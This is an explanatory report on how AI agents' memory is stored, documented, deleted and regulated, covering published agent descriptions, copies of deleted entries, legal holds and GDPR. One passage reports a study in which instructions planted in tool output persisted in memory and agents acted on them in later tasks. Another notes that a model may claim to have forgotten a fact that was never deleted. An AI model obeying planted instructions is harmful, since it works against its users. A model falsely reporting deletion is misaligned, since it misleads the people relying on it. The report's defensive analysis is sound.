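# Documenting the memory of AI agents: storage, scope, forgetting and risk assessment

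## What an AI agent's memory is and how it works

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, for example to search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or run code. Its memory is the information that the system keeps from one step to the next, and increasingly from one task to the next, so that it can influence what the agent does later. Some of this information lasts only as long as a conversation, while some, such as a user's preferences or a note on a failed repair, lasts for months. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the research, describes an assistant that debugs a large codebase over a week of sessions. Without memory, the assistant works out the directory layout again every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Even a modest memory lets it avoid approaches that have already failed.

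In most AI agents, ordinary software around the model stores information and feeds it back in. The model itself keeps nothing, although the word "memory" suggests that it does.

### Why a language model keeps nothing between calls

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. The model uses its weights to turn input text into output text, and this use does not change them. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, therefore tells programmers that each request for text is "independent and stateless".

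A chatbot can refer to the start of a conversation because the software sends that text to the model again. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on the Claude models, gives an example. The first request contains only a greeting and is 12 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models read text). A later request contains the greeting, a reply and a new question, and is 30 tokens long. The guide adds that programmers can write the earlier replies themselves instead of using Claude's. The model has no record of its own to check the transcript against.

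OpenAI and Anthropic can now store the transcript for the programmer. OpenAI offers conversation objects that a program can reopen in later sessions or on other devices, and Anthropic is testing message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. The earlier text must still be part of the model's input, and OpenAI charges for it as input again when a programmer chains a new request to an old one.

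The context window is the limit on how much text a model can read at one time. It covers everything in a single request, including the model's own output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's most capable model, of which input can fill 922,000. That is room for several long novels, but the window empties when the session ends, and the text is lost unless something outside the model has kept it. Models also use long inputs imperfectly. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, an effect engineers call context rot. Du notes that models recall material from the middle of a long input less reliably than material from either end. Du also cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, in which agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks and agents with only a long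 context completed roughly 45%.

Anthropic's *Memory tool* shows how the software around a model can store information outside the context window. Suppose a user asks for help with a customer's complaint. The model outputs a structured request to view a directory named "memories". The programmer's application runs this request and returns a list of two files, one with service guidelines and one with refund policies. The model then requests the guidelines, and the application adds their text to the context window, where the model can use it like any other input while drafting its answer. To save a note, the model outputs the text and the application writes it to a file. Anthropic automatically adds a standing instruction for the model to check the directory before doing anything else and to record its progress, because the context window might reset at any moment.

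The programmer therefore has complete control over the files. A later session continues from the same memory only if the application provides the same files. If someone has edited them between sessions, the model reads the edited version.

### Session memory, persistent memory and what resembles them

Session memory is information kept for the length of one conversation or task, such as the transcript, the results of tool calls or a plan. Persistent memory is information kept outside the model and available in later sessions, and each item in it is called a memory entry. Both kinds can use the same mechanism. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes a single store whose short-term and long-term roles depend on how and when a system uses it. For example, a progress note in a file is session memory if the software wipes the file at the end of the task, but persistent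 memory if the next session reads it.

Knowledge in the model's weights comes from training and is the same for everyone who uses that version of the model. It also has a cutoff date, which OpenAI gives as 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. The model can take account of later events only when text about them enters its context window. Unlike a file, the weights have no lines of text that someone could find and delete.

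Researchers disagree about whether anything in a model's weights should count as agent memory. Hu and colleagues include it, because some experimental systems write what an agent has learned into the weights. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines agent memory more narrowly, as an external repository between the frozen knowledge in the weights and a changing environment. The narrower definition fits the commercial tools described above, which keep everything that outlasts a call outside the model.

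Retrieval from a fixed document collection is the hardest of these to tell apart from persistent memory. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a body of text for passages relevant to a question and puts them in the context window. The original version fetched passages from Wikipedia. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) call RAG retrieval-centred and memory lifecycle-centred, because memory also requires decisions about what to store, when to update it and how to delete it. The search technique alone does not distinguish the two, since memory systems can also use RAG. Anthropic uses it, for example, when a user asks Claude to look through past conversations. Hu and colleagues concede that the boundary has blurred and that both research communities claim some of the same systems.

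A workable test for persistent memory is whether the agent's own activity changes what it can find in a later session. A log of its customer conversations passes this test because each conversation adds to it, but a product manual that the agent only reads does not. By this test, an agent that can edit the company's wiki has persistent memory, even if its makers describe the wiki as a reference source.

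### The cycle of writing, managing and reading

Du describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give a compact notation for an agent that works through a series of sessions. With R for the reading step, it comes to two lines:

M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t))

c(t) = R(M(t−1), x(t))

Take an agent that orders a household's groceries once a week, and suppose that this is week five.

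| Symbol | Meaning | In the grocery example |
|---|---|---|
| t | the number of the session | 5 |
| M(t−1) | the store as the previous session left it | "Deliver on Thursday evening"; "Peanut butter every week" |
| x(t) | the user's request | "The usual, but no peanuts from now on: Tom is allergic" |
| R | the read path, which selects entries | a search for entries that bear on a grocery order |
| c(t) | the selected text, which joins the request in the context window | both entries |
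| τ(t) | the trajectory: the request, every action with its result, and the final response | the message, the searches in the shop, a notice that milk has run out, the confirmation |
| U | the write path, together with any upkeep of the store | software that picks out the allergy and removes the peanut butter |
| M(t) | the store after the session | "Deliver on Thursday evening"; "Tom is allergic to peanuts" |

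Before the first session the store, M(0), is empty. In week six the agent reads M(5), and so on.

Luo and colleagues stress that the store M and the selection c are different. Suppose that in week six the user asks for a birthday cake, and R returns only entries that resemble the word "cake". The peanut allergy is in M(5) but not in c(6), so the agent chooses a cake without taking it into account. Inspecting the store alone would not reveal the problem.

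Du stresses that U does more than append entries: in a well-designed system, it also summarises, removes duplicates, ranks entries by priority, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. Hu and colleagues split U into two operations. Formation turns the raw material of a session into candidate entries, and evolution fits the candidates into the existing store by merging, correcting or discarding them. This split helps diagnose why an entry is missing. If the allergy is absent from M(5), either formation failed to extract it from the conversation or evolution dropped it afterwards, and the two faults have different remedies.

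The timing of memory reads and writes is looser in real systems than in the formulas. Yang and colleagues have the agent read memory once before each session and write to it once afterwards. In Du's version of the equations, the agent reads and writes at every step, and Hu and colleagues allow any schedule in between. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model may open or change a file at any point in a task, so an entry can affect later actions in the same task.

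The cycle is also a feedback loop, because the agent's actions determine U's input, and what U writes affects later actions. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. Yang and colleagues left the retrieved text c out of the record that they passed to the write path, so that old entries would not be copied in again every time. But an entry that changed what the agent did can still influence the store through the record of that action.

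Du explains what U should keep by comparing an agent's memory to the belief state in a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting without seeing the full state of the world. A belief state summarizes everything observed so far. Ideally, it is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it is as good as the entire history for choosing the next action. An agent's memory serves the same purpose, but with cruder methods and limited storage and computing time. Nobody knows in advance which details will matter, and Du observes that heavy compression can discard a rare fact that later turns out to be critical. Storing everything avoids that loss but adds noise to the search and increases the amount of personal data someone must be accountable for.

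### Names for kinds of memory

Most writing on the subject borrows four labels from psychology. Working memory is whatever the context window holds. Episodic memory records particular events. In Du's example, a user corrected the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as the conclusion that this user prefers the day before the month. Du adds that episodes rarely turn into a fact like this by themselves, and that most systems need an explicit prompt or a rule to trigger the change. Procedural memory holds reusable skills. Du's example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and saves each verified routine as a runnable program with a description in plain language.

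Han and colleagues use these labels only as vocabulary and caution against treating them as evidence that a language model's memory is equivalent to a person's. The labels don't specify a mechanism, and all four kinds of content could be stored in one text file.

Hu and colleagues wanted something finer than "short-term" and "long-term", and they sort the field along three lines:

- *Forms* concern what carries the memory. It may be token-level, which means separate units that people can read and edit; parametric, in the weights; or latent, in the internal values that a model computes as it processes text.
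- *Functions* concern what the memory is for: factual memory, experiential memory (what the agent has learned about doing its job) and working memory.
- *Dynamics* concern how it changes, through formation, evolution and retrieval.

Tom's allergy is a token-level, factual entry in this scheme. Luo and colleagues instead classify memories by how far the system has processed its records. Storage is the raw record, reflection adds a critique or correction, and experience is a general rule drawn from many records. For the grocery agent, these might be the log of a rejected order, a note that this shop refuses orders below a certain amount, and a rule to check any shop's minimum before ordering.

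Suppose that two grocery agents each hold the entry about Tom. In one, only Tom's family can read the entry, any of them can correct it, and the software deletes it after a year without use. In the other, a supermarket chain shares the entry among the agents in all its branches and keeps it indefinitely, and only the chain's engineers can change it. Both entries are semantic, factual and token-level, but a parent, a data protection officer or a security engineer would judge the two systems quite differently. The labels describe the kind of content but not who shares it, how long it lasts or who can change it.

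In a survey, Du treats who decides what to store, retrieve and discard as a separate dimension, perhaps the most consequential and least discussed. Developers may set fixed rules, let the model decide through its tool calls, or train a policy for the purpose. In another survey, Han and colleagues ask, for every type of memory, whether it survives the current conversation, whether anyone can correct a harmful entry without side effects, and how the system can prove what it remembered and remove it when necessary. Answering such questions requires facts about the particular deployed agent.

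### Why the memory needs a description of its own

Two copies of the grocery agent that run the same model with the same tools and get the same request for a birthday cake may well order different cakes if only one has the allergy in its memory store.

Yang and colleagues measured such a difference by running one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, through the same 93 series of tasks with five different memory systems. Early in each series, they planted an instruction in the output of a tool. The agent acted on that instruction in 7.8% of the later tasks with one memory system and in 21.0% with another. The share of all tasks that it completed correctly ranged from 66% to 80%. The memory systems differed both in what they stored and in how much text they returned to the model, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the stored entries. Even so, the model name and list of tools would have been identical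 for all five agents. A memory description, the document that sets out how an agent's memory works, covers what differed between them.

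## What published descriptions of agents say about memory

Outsiders who want to know how an agent's memory works usually have to start with what its developer has published. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed this material for 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Perplexity's Comet browser. They looked for information on 45 fields per agent, from its price to its emergency stop, and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 fields.

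Most of the gaps are in the fields on safety and on how agents deal with websites and other people. Memory belongs to the technical fields, so it is probably filled in more often, but the entries may contain little detail. A field counts as filled if it contains any information, and filled fields average 14 words.

### One field for memory

Only one of the 45 fields, "Memory architecture", is about memory. The annotators' entire instruction for it was "Types employed (short-term, long-term, consensus, episodic)". Short-term and long-term correspond roughly to session and persistent memory. Consensus memory usually means knowledge that several agents share.

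The instruction for the field on user approval is much more detailed. It required annotators to find out which actions need the user's approval, whether one approval also covers later actions, and whether the user can revoke it. None of the 45 fields covers the equivalent questions for memory, which are what the agent stores, how long it keeps an entry, and whether the user can delete it. The closest is a request for "data residency" (where a company keeps its data), which is part of the field for the company's legal name.

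An annotator could follow the memory instruction perfectly and still give the same answer for both of the grocery agents described earlier, the family's and the supermarket chain's. Staufer and colleagues were describing whole agents, though, and could hardly give every component a dozen fields. They also say that no comparable framework for documenting agents exists apart from their Index and its 2024 predecessor.

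### What ten of the entries contain

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one of the best-documented entries in the AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues printed it in full as their sample because it had no gaps. The entire memory field is "Hierarchical markdown memory". Markdown is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists, so a reader learns that the memory consists of text files arranged in levels of some kind. The entry for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has almost the same phrase.

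The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry is less detailed. The annotators wrote that the browser "Has memory", but that they had found little about how it was implemented. The phrase "Has memory" is ambiguous. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), includes as memory any information that outlasts a single call to the model and can reach the agent later. By that definition, a chatbot has memory if its software just sends the transcript back with each message. Comet's memory could be the record of the current task or a profile of the user built up over months, and these raise very different privacy questions.

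The AI Agent Index's entry for Microsoft's *Copilot Agents* includes the statement "Has a memory system" and a link to further details. For Salesforce's Agentforce, the index's annotators cite an article that "suggests you can make agents with memory". The wording is tentative partly because of the kind of product. Thirteen of the 30 agents are enterprise platforms, on which customers typically build their own agents, and for platforms the annotators described the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. The Agentforce entry therefore shows what is possible on the platform. Whether a particular bank's Agentforce agent remembers its callers depends on how the bank has configured it, so someone at the bank would have to document that.

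The AI Agent Index's entry for *Gemini CLI*, a Google agent that runs in a terminal, is the most detailed of the ten. The agent's memory is a plain-text Markdown file, which the user can view and edit by hand. The agent adds to the file with a tool called "save_memory", which keeps information across sessions. The index describes the memory of ChatGPT and ChatGPT Agent in one shared sentence, reporting that each can access the chat history and "a store of memories". The annotators found no information about memory for Google's Gemini chatbot or for Gemini Enterprise, its workplace version.

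Five of these ten entries give some idea of what the memory consists of, three show only that it exists or could exist, and two are blank. Only the Gemini CLI entry mentions a user control, which is an editable file. None of the ten memory fields includes an expiry time or lists the people and agents who share the stored entries. None uses any of the four memory types in the instruction, which suggests that developers do not describe their products in those terms.

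These ten entries make up a third of the Index, but they are not a random sample. Eight cover products of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the companies whose safety reporting Staufer and colleagues found most extensive. The remaining 20 entries could be better on memory, but that seems unlikely.

### ChatGPT Agent with and without memory

ChatGPT Agent is a version of ChatGPT that operates a browser and a terminal on a remote computer. According to the memory field of the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, it can draw on past chats and stored memories. The guardrails field conflicts with this: "Memory is also disabled at launch for Agent." The annotators cite OpenAI's safety report for this statement, which they list right after OpenAI's training against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read).

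Both statements could be true. OpenAI launched the agent on 17 July 2025, and the Index describes agents as of 31 December 2025, so the company may have switched memory on in between. Or the annotator may have copied the sentence from the entry for ordinary ChatGPT, which has identical wording. Each expert annotated one category of fields for all the agents. This keeps the memory fields comparable, but it probably also meant that different people wrote the memory and guardrails fields of this entry, which would make such a slip hard to notice.

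The entry does not settle the matter, because neither statement is dated or gives the default setting. Suppose a company approved ChatGPT Agent in August 2025 because it had no memory, and OpenAI introduced memory in November. If memory was on by default, the agent would have started keeping material from the company's work while its name, tools and approval stayed the same. If it was off by default, nothing would have changed until an employee turned it on. The company could know which had happened only from a description that gave the date of the change and the default setting.

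Dates matter all the more because agents change quickly. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser and another of the 30 agents in the Index, appeared on 21 October 2025. Its announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), now carries a notice that the product "has since been deprecated". *From context to dreams* (2026), by the software company Red Hat, reported that by June 2026 most leading vendors were introducing memory features, such as Anthropic's "Memory and Dreaming" product. Staufer and colleagues archived every web page they linked to, so a reader can still check an entry against the page as the annotators saw it.

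### What the developers' own pages add

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives far more detail than the three words in the Index. It describes two kinds of memory. The user writes files named CLAUDE.md, which hold standing instructions such as coding standards. The model writes the "auto memory", which holds the user's preferences and corrections, as well as facts about the project that are not evident from the code.

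Claude Code loads both at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory. A preference on line 240 would be stored but missing from the context window when work begins.

When the context window fills up during a long session, Claude Code can replace the history with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. Anthropic explains that a CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder survives compaction because the software reads it again from disk afterwards. An instruction that the user typed only into the conversation is lost unless the summary includes it.

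*Claude Code Memory*, a guide by the software vendor Vectorize, adds that auto memory is stored in a folder in the user's home directory, with an index file named MEMORY.md and optional files on topics such as debugging. Each code repository (a project's files and their change history) has its own folder, which all of the user's working copies share. A user can switch auto memory off with a command or in the project's settings. According to Anthropic, subagents, the helpers to which Claude Code delegates parts of a task, can keep their own auto memories, so someone who clears the main folder should check for theirs as well.

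The phrase "Hierarchical markdown memory" could equally describe an agent that reads only the user's instructions or one that also takes notes on its user. The table compares the two kinds of Claude Code memory with what the Index lists for Gemini CLI and ChatGPT.

| | Claude Code, CLAUDE.md | Claude Code, auto memory | Gemini CLI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes entries | the user | the model | the model, through a tool, or the user by hand | not in the memory field |
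| Storage | Markdown files | Markdown files in the user's home directory | a plain-text Markdown file | chat history and a store of memories |
| Scope | one project, or the user's own defaults | one code repository | several sessions; projects not mentioned | not in the memory field |
| What the software loads | the file, at the start of every session | the first 200 lines or 25 KB | not in the entry | not in the memory field |
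| How the user changes or removes entries | edits the file | edits the files, or switches the feature off | edits the file | not in the memory field |
| Source and date | Anthropic, current documentation | Anthropic, current documentation; Vectorize | AI Agent Index, 31 December 2025 | AI Agent Index, 31 December 2025 |

The ChatGPT column is nearly empty because the annotators linked to a page of details instead of summarising it, so the Index does not show that OpenAI keeps those details secret. An assessor would have to follow the link, check that the page applies to the same product and plan, and note the date.

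The table has no separate row for expiry, because text files don't expire unless a program enforces an expiry time. A line in CLAUDE.md or Gemini CLI's memory file stays until the user, the agent or another program removes it.

The coding agents are easier to describe, probably because they keep their notes in files on the user's own computer, where the user can open and read them. Users of a hosted service such as ChatGPT see only what the developer chooses to display, so they depend much more on the documentation.

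### Memory in system cards

A system card is a report in which a developer describes the tests and safeguards behind a release. Most are about models. Staufer and colleagues count four agents with a card specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (In a case study in the same paper they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so the category is evidently not a sharp one.)

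The only fact about memory that the Index takes from the ChatGPT Agent card is that OpenAI launched the agent with memory off. OpenAI's tests covered prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), biological and cyber risks, and several other subjects. If OpenAI tested the agent as it launched it, the results apply to an agent that starts every session with an empty store. They cannot show whether an instruction planted in one session would affect a task in a later one, the kind of failure that Yang and colleagues measured. If OpenAI later switched memory on, it would need to supplement the old results.

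Claude Code's entry relies on the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that can run inside it. The annotators cite the card's section on agentic misuse and a benchmark in which testers attack the model's use of tools. Both matter for a coding agent, but neither tests CLAUDE.md files or auto memory. Staufer and colleagues warn that safety-critical behaviour arises from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model's capabilities.

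Research papers about experimental agents sometimes give more detail, including what the agent stored, what went wrong in the store and what the agent then did. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a blog post, relays what Google's researchers wrote about a Gemini agent that played Pokémon. The agent kept a list of its goals. If a hallucination (a false statement made up by the model) got onto the list, the agent kept pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals. Google's team calls this "context poisoning".

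Commercial agents keep similar lists. Claude Code displays its to-dos, and Gemini CLI has a tool for managing the subtasks of a complex request. The Index records Claude Code's list under monitoring and Gemini CLI's tool under "observation space", the field for an agent's sources of information, so a reader who looked only at the memory fields would miss both.

### "None found" and "None"

In the paper, "None found" means that the annotators found no public information about a feature, while "None" means that they confirmed its absence. However, their guide told them to write "None found" when they were confident that the information did not exist, and "UNSURE" when it might exist somewhere. The paper's weaker definition of "None found" is safer to rely on, since a search can miss a page.

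The AI Agent Index gives "None found" in the memory field for Google's Gemini chatbot, and its *Gemini Enterprise* entry gives the same for Google's workplace product. But on an undated page about Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud quotes the telephone company AT&T on its use of "Agent Memory Bank" for long-term memory. In slides for a talk at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Google (2025) also listed "Agent Memory" among the tools of its Gemini platform for employees. Either name might refer to a component outside the product that the annotators examined, or to a later version of it. Even so, "None found" was weak evidence that Gemini Enterprise had no memory.

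An assessor can set aside the risks of stored entries after a confirmed "None", but only for that version and date. After "None found", those risks stay open until the developer answers a question or somebody runs a test.

Staufer and colleagues used public documents and, where they could, opened accounts and tried demonstrations, but they did not test the agents' memory. They acknowledge on the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page that inaccuracies may remain. A basic test of persistent memory takes a few minutes. A tester could tell Comet about an invented preference, end the session, start a new one and ask for something to which the preference applies. If Comet uses the preference, it had persistent memory on that account on that day. Failure to use it is weaker evidence, because Comet may have stored the preference and failed to retrieve it. For open-source agents such as Gemini CLI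 and Codex, the annotators could have read the code that handles memory, but they used only the documentation.

They also gave each company about four weeks, from 12 December 2025, to correct its draft entries. About 23% replied at all, and only four of 30 offered substantive comments. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about an entry's accuracy from a company's silence. Both statements about ChatGPT Agent's memory remained after a second annotator's review, an automated check with GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's opportunity to object.

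## Where memories are stored and what deleting one must reach

Users of Claude Code or Gemini CLI can open the agent's memory file, find a line and delete it. Other agents use storage that makes this harder, and the software around an agent usually makes copies of what the agent stores. Someone who wants an agent to forget a fact therefore has to know where the entry is and what the system has made from it.

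### Six kinds of storage

Hu and colleagues allow a memory store to have any structure, such as a text buffer, a key-value store, a vector database, a graph or a mixture of these. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives a similar list. It also counts a system's activity logs as memory and calls them "shadow memory".

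An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A vector index stores embeddings and returns the ones closest to the embedding of a query, so a search for "safe antibiotics" can find an entry about penicillin even if they share no words.

The table shows how each kind of storage would hold the fact that a user is allergic to penicillin.

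| Storage | What it holds | How the software finds it | Can a person read, correct and delete this one fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | a message among other text | no search; the model reads everything | Partly: a product may display the text, but only the software can leave it out of the next request |
| Plain file | a line of text | loads the file or searches it for words | Yes, in any text editor |
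| Key-value or relational database | a value under the name "allergy", or a row in a table of facts | by the exact name, or by a query on a column | Yes, with access to the database or a page that displays its rows |
| Vector index | an embedding, usually with the text beside it | by closeness to the embedding of the query | The text, yes; the numbers mean nothing to a reader, and a correction requires a new embedding |
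| Graph | the nodes "user" and "penicillin", joined by the link "allergic to" | by following links from a node | Yes, with a suitable tool |
| Learned parameters | small changes across many weights | no lookup; the weights shape every output | No |

Even where the last column is "yes", deletion can leave information behind or remove too much. If a memory file is in a code repository, the repository's history keeps deleted lines. Many database applications only mark a row as deleted and hide it, and some vector indexes do the same until their next rebuild. In a graph, removing the "allergic to" link between a user and "penicillin" leaves the user's other links in place, and a link to "penicillin alternatives" reveals the allergy. Removing the "penicillin" node instead would also delete the record of everyone else's penicillin allergy.

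Correction can also fail. When a user corrects a statement in a chat, the original stays in the conversation and the model reads both. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated information often remains close in meaning to the question, so a vector search can return the old entry along with the new one, or instead of it.

An operator who deletes the text of an entry but keeps its embedding has not deleted the fact. People can't read an embedding directly, but anyone with access to the index and the embedding model can use it to test a guess. For example, they can compute the embedding of "allergic to penicillin" and look for a close match among one person's vectors.

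Memories are hardest to delete when they are stored in learned parameters. The operator can retrain the model without the fact, which is expensive, or try to make the model unlearn it, which is difficult to verify. If the system keeps a small separate set of weights for each user, the operator can delete that set, but this also deletes everything else the system learned about the user.

### One allergy and its copies

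Suppose a user writes to an assistant on 3 March, "Book me a dentist, and tell them I'm allergic to penicillin." One company runs the assistant and sends its requests to another company's language model. On 1 June the user opens a page of saved memories, finds "The user is allergic to penicillin" and presses delete. The button removes the entry and its embedding, as a simple implementation would. The retention periods in the table are invented but ordinary.

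| Copy | How it arose | After the user presses delete | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | the application saved the conversation | remains | deleting the chat |
| Memory entry | the write path extracted the fact | gone | |
| Embedding | the application computed it from the entry | gone | |
| Summary | a weekly job condensed all entries into a profile: "Prefers mornings, nervous at the dentist, penicillin allergy" | remains | rebuilding the profile from the remaining entries |
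| Cache | the application kept recently assembled text to save time | remains for up to an hour | expiry, or clearing the cache |
| Application log | the application recorded each request in full | remains for up to 30 days | expiry |
| Model provider's log | the provider recorded the same requests | remains for up to 30 days | expiry, on the provider's terms |
| Backup | a nightly job copied the database | remains for up to 35 days | expiry |
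| Email to the dentist | the agent sent it | remains | only the dental practice can delete it |

Seven of the nine copies survive. The application logs an entry again each time the read path selects it, so entries that the agent uses often leave the most traces, and the logs still contain the allergy in June, three months after the conversation.

Typing "forget my allergy" into the chat could be worse than pressing the delete button. The model may reply that it has forgotten whether or not the application has deleted anything, and the request adds the allergy to another transcript. The AEPD similarly distinguishes switching off memory storage from merely telling an agent to disregard what it has stored.

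The summary can also restore the deleted entry. The following Sunday, the weekly job writes a new profile from the old one and the week's conversations, carrying over the words "penicillin allergy" from the old profile. Another process then compares the new profile with the saved entries, finds none about an allergy and adds one. The user sees the same fact on the page again, with a new identifier and a date in June. Software that rescans old transcripts for facts worth keeping would also restore the entry.

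Luo and colleagues give a more general reason for the difficulty. In a store of raw records, each entry corresponds to one recorded event, so a deletion has a clear target. Once the system has refined a record into a new entry, that entry exists independently of the original, and a general rule may draw on dozens of records. For example, the assistant might have learned to book only practices that ask about drug allergies beforehand. This rule doesn't include penicillin or even the fact that the user has an allergy, and it is debatable whether deleting the record of the allergy should also delete the rule.

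Most of these cases are manageable if the software records provenance by storing, with every derived copy, the identifiers of the entries it came from. The software can then find the profile and rebuild it without the allergy. It also needs a list of deletions so that it does not extract the fact from the transcript again and can repeat the deletions after restoring a backup. If the list contains only identifiers, the software cannot use it to recognise the same fact in a new sentence. A fingerprint of the exact wording would not match a rewording such as "penicillin allergy", and storing the text itself would create another copy of what the user wanted to delete.

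### Retention periods, delayed purging and legal holds

A retention period is how long an operator keeps a given kind of data. Under delayed purging, the operator hides an item immediately and removes it from its systems later. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes this practice for ChatGPT. A deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. For companies that build on its models, OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, or never logs them if the company has a "zero data retention" agreement.

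Retention periods can add up. The application keeps its log of the last request that used the penicillin entry for 30 days. If the nightly backups include the logs, the last backup containing that request is kept for another 35 days. A record of the allergy can therefore remain for about 65 days after the request.

OpenAI's 30-day period has an exception for legal and security reasons. One such reason is a legal hold, a duty to keep material that may be evidence in a lawsuit, which suspends ordinary deletion. The best-known example for AI conversations comes from The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, filed in late 2023, in which the newspaper asked for an order to preserve users' chat logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, OpenAI opposed the request in January 2025 as disproportionate and contrary to its retention policies.

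Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued the order on 13 May 2025. It covered even temporary chats and the outputs that paying customers received through OpenAI's API (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (MLex, 2025). She refused to reconsider the order, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it.

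The order to keep deleted data covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI had never stored. OpenAI moved the preserved material to a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. OpenAI's account covers chats and API content but does not mention the separate store of memories that ChatGPT can also use.

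The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang made into an order on 9 October. OpenAI agreed to keep preserving the older data, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. MLex reports that it also agreed to preserve the outputs of certain agreed accounts. If a Plus subscriber in Chicago deleted a chat on 20 June 2025, for example, it would have been gone by 20 July under the normal policy, but OpenAI could still have been holding it in October. OpenAI's update of 22 October gave no end date for the storage.

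In January 2026 Stein upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million de-identified logs. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. On 2 November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

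A statement such as "deleted within 30 days" describes what an operator does when nothing prevents deletion. That statement was wrong for most ChatGPT plans for months in 2025.

### What European data protection law asks of agent memory

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in the EU, and the UK has its own version. Three GDPR provisions are directly relevant to stored memories.

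The right of access in Article 15 lets people ask for a copy of their personal data and ask what it is used for, who receives it, how long it will be stored and, if it was not collected from them, where it came from. An operator can give the storage period and source of a memory entry only if it has recorded them.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when the operator no longer needs it, or when they withdraw their consent and the operator has no other legal ground for keeping it. The exceptions include legal claims and legal obligations, but the obligations must arise under EU or member-state law, so an American court order does not clearly qualify. On its own page, OpenAI raised the question of whether the preservation order violated the GDPR, but answered only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand.

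Under Article 5's principle of storage limitation, an operator may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the data's purpose requires. This is hard to apply to a general assistant, because a vague purpose gives no basis for judging whether a retention period is too long. A booking agent needs the penicillin allergy only until the dentist has it, but an agent whose purpose is "to help the user" might need it forever. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists overly broad purposes among the new risks of agentic AI.

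The ICO published its report on 8 January 2026, and the AEPD followed on 18 February. Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists two more texts, a November 2025 report by the European Data Protection Supervisor and guidance by Türkiye's authority from 12 March 2026. These texts differ in standing, and Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO's report is explicitly not guidance. But one of the report's main findings is that an agent's design affects how the law applies and how people exercise their rights.

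The AEPD is much more specific, although it doesn't cover the use of agents at home. It expects organisations to build access, correction, erasure, restriction and objection into an agent's memory and logs from the start. A justified access request can cover the prompts people have written, so an operator who exports only the page of saved memories may have answered it incompletely.

Finding the data can be harder than deleting it. If the user had written "my sister Ana is allergic to penicillin", the entry would be in the user's account but concern Ana's health. Ana may never have used the assistant, and a search for her data by account number would miss the entry. The AEPD recommends a catalogued memory that staff can search by content. It also warns that outside services may keep personal data in their own logs or in the memories of their own agents. Under Article 19, the operator must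 tell recipients about an erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In the penicillin example, the dental practice would get such a notice, though it may well have to keep its patient records.

Health data like this allergy belongs to the GDPR's special categories, which have stricter rules. The AEPD wants designers to consider how long agents keep such data and to prevent agents from remembering unnecessary data by default. It suggests setting separate retention periods for each category of data and each component, and letting persistent memory be turned off for high-risk subtasks.

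### Erasing data and keeping logs

Suppose that on 10 June the user asks the assistant about a prescription for amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The assistant raises no objection and the user has a reaction. An investigator would want to know whether the allergy entry existed that day. If it did, the read path failed. If it didn't, either the user or a fault had deleted it. An operator that has erased every trace of the entry cannot tell which of these happened, or show that it deleted the entry at the user's request.

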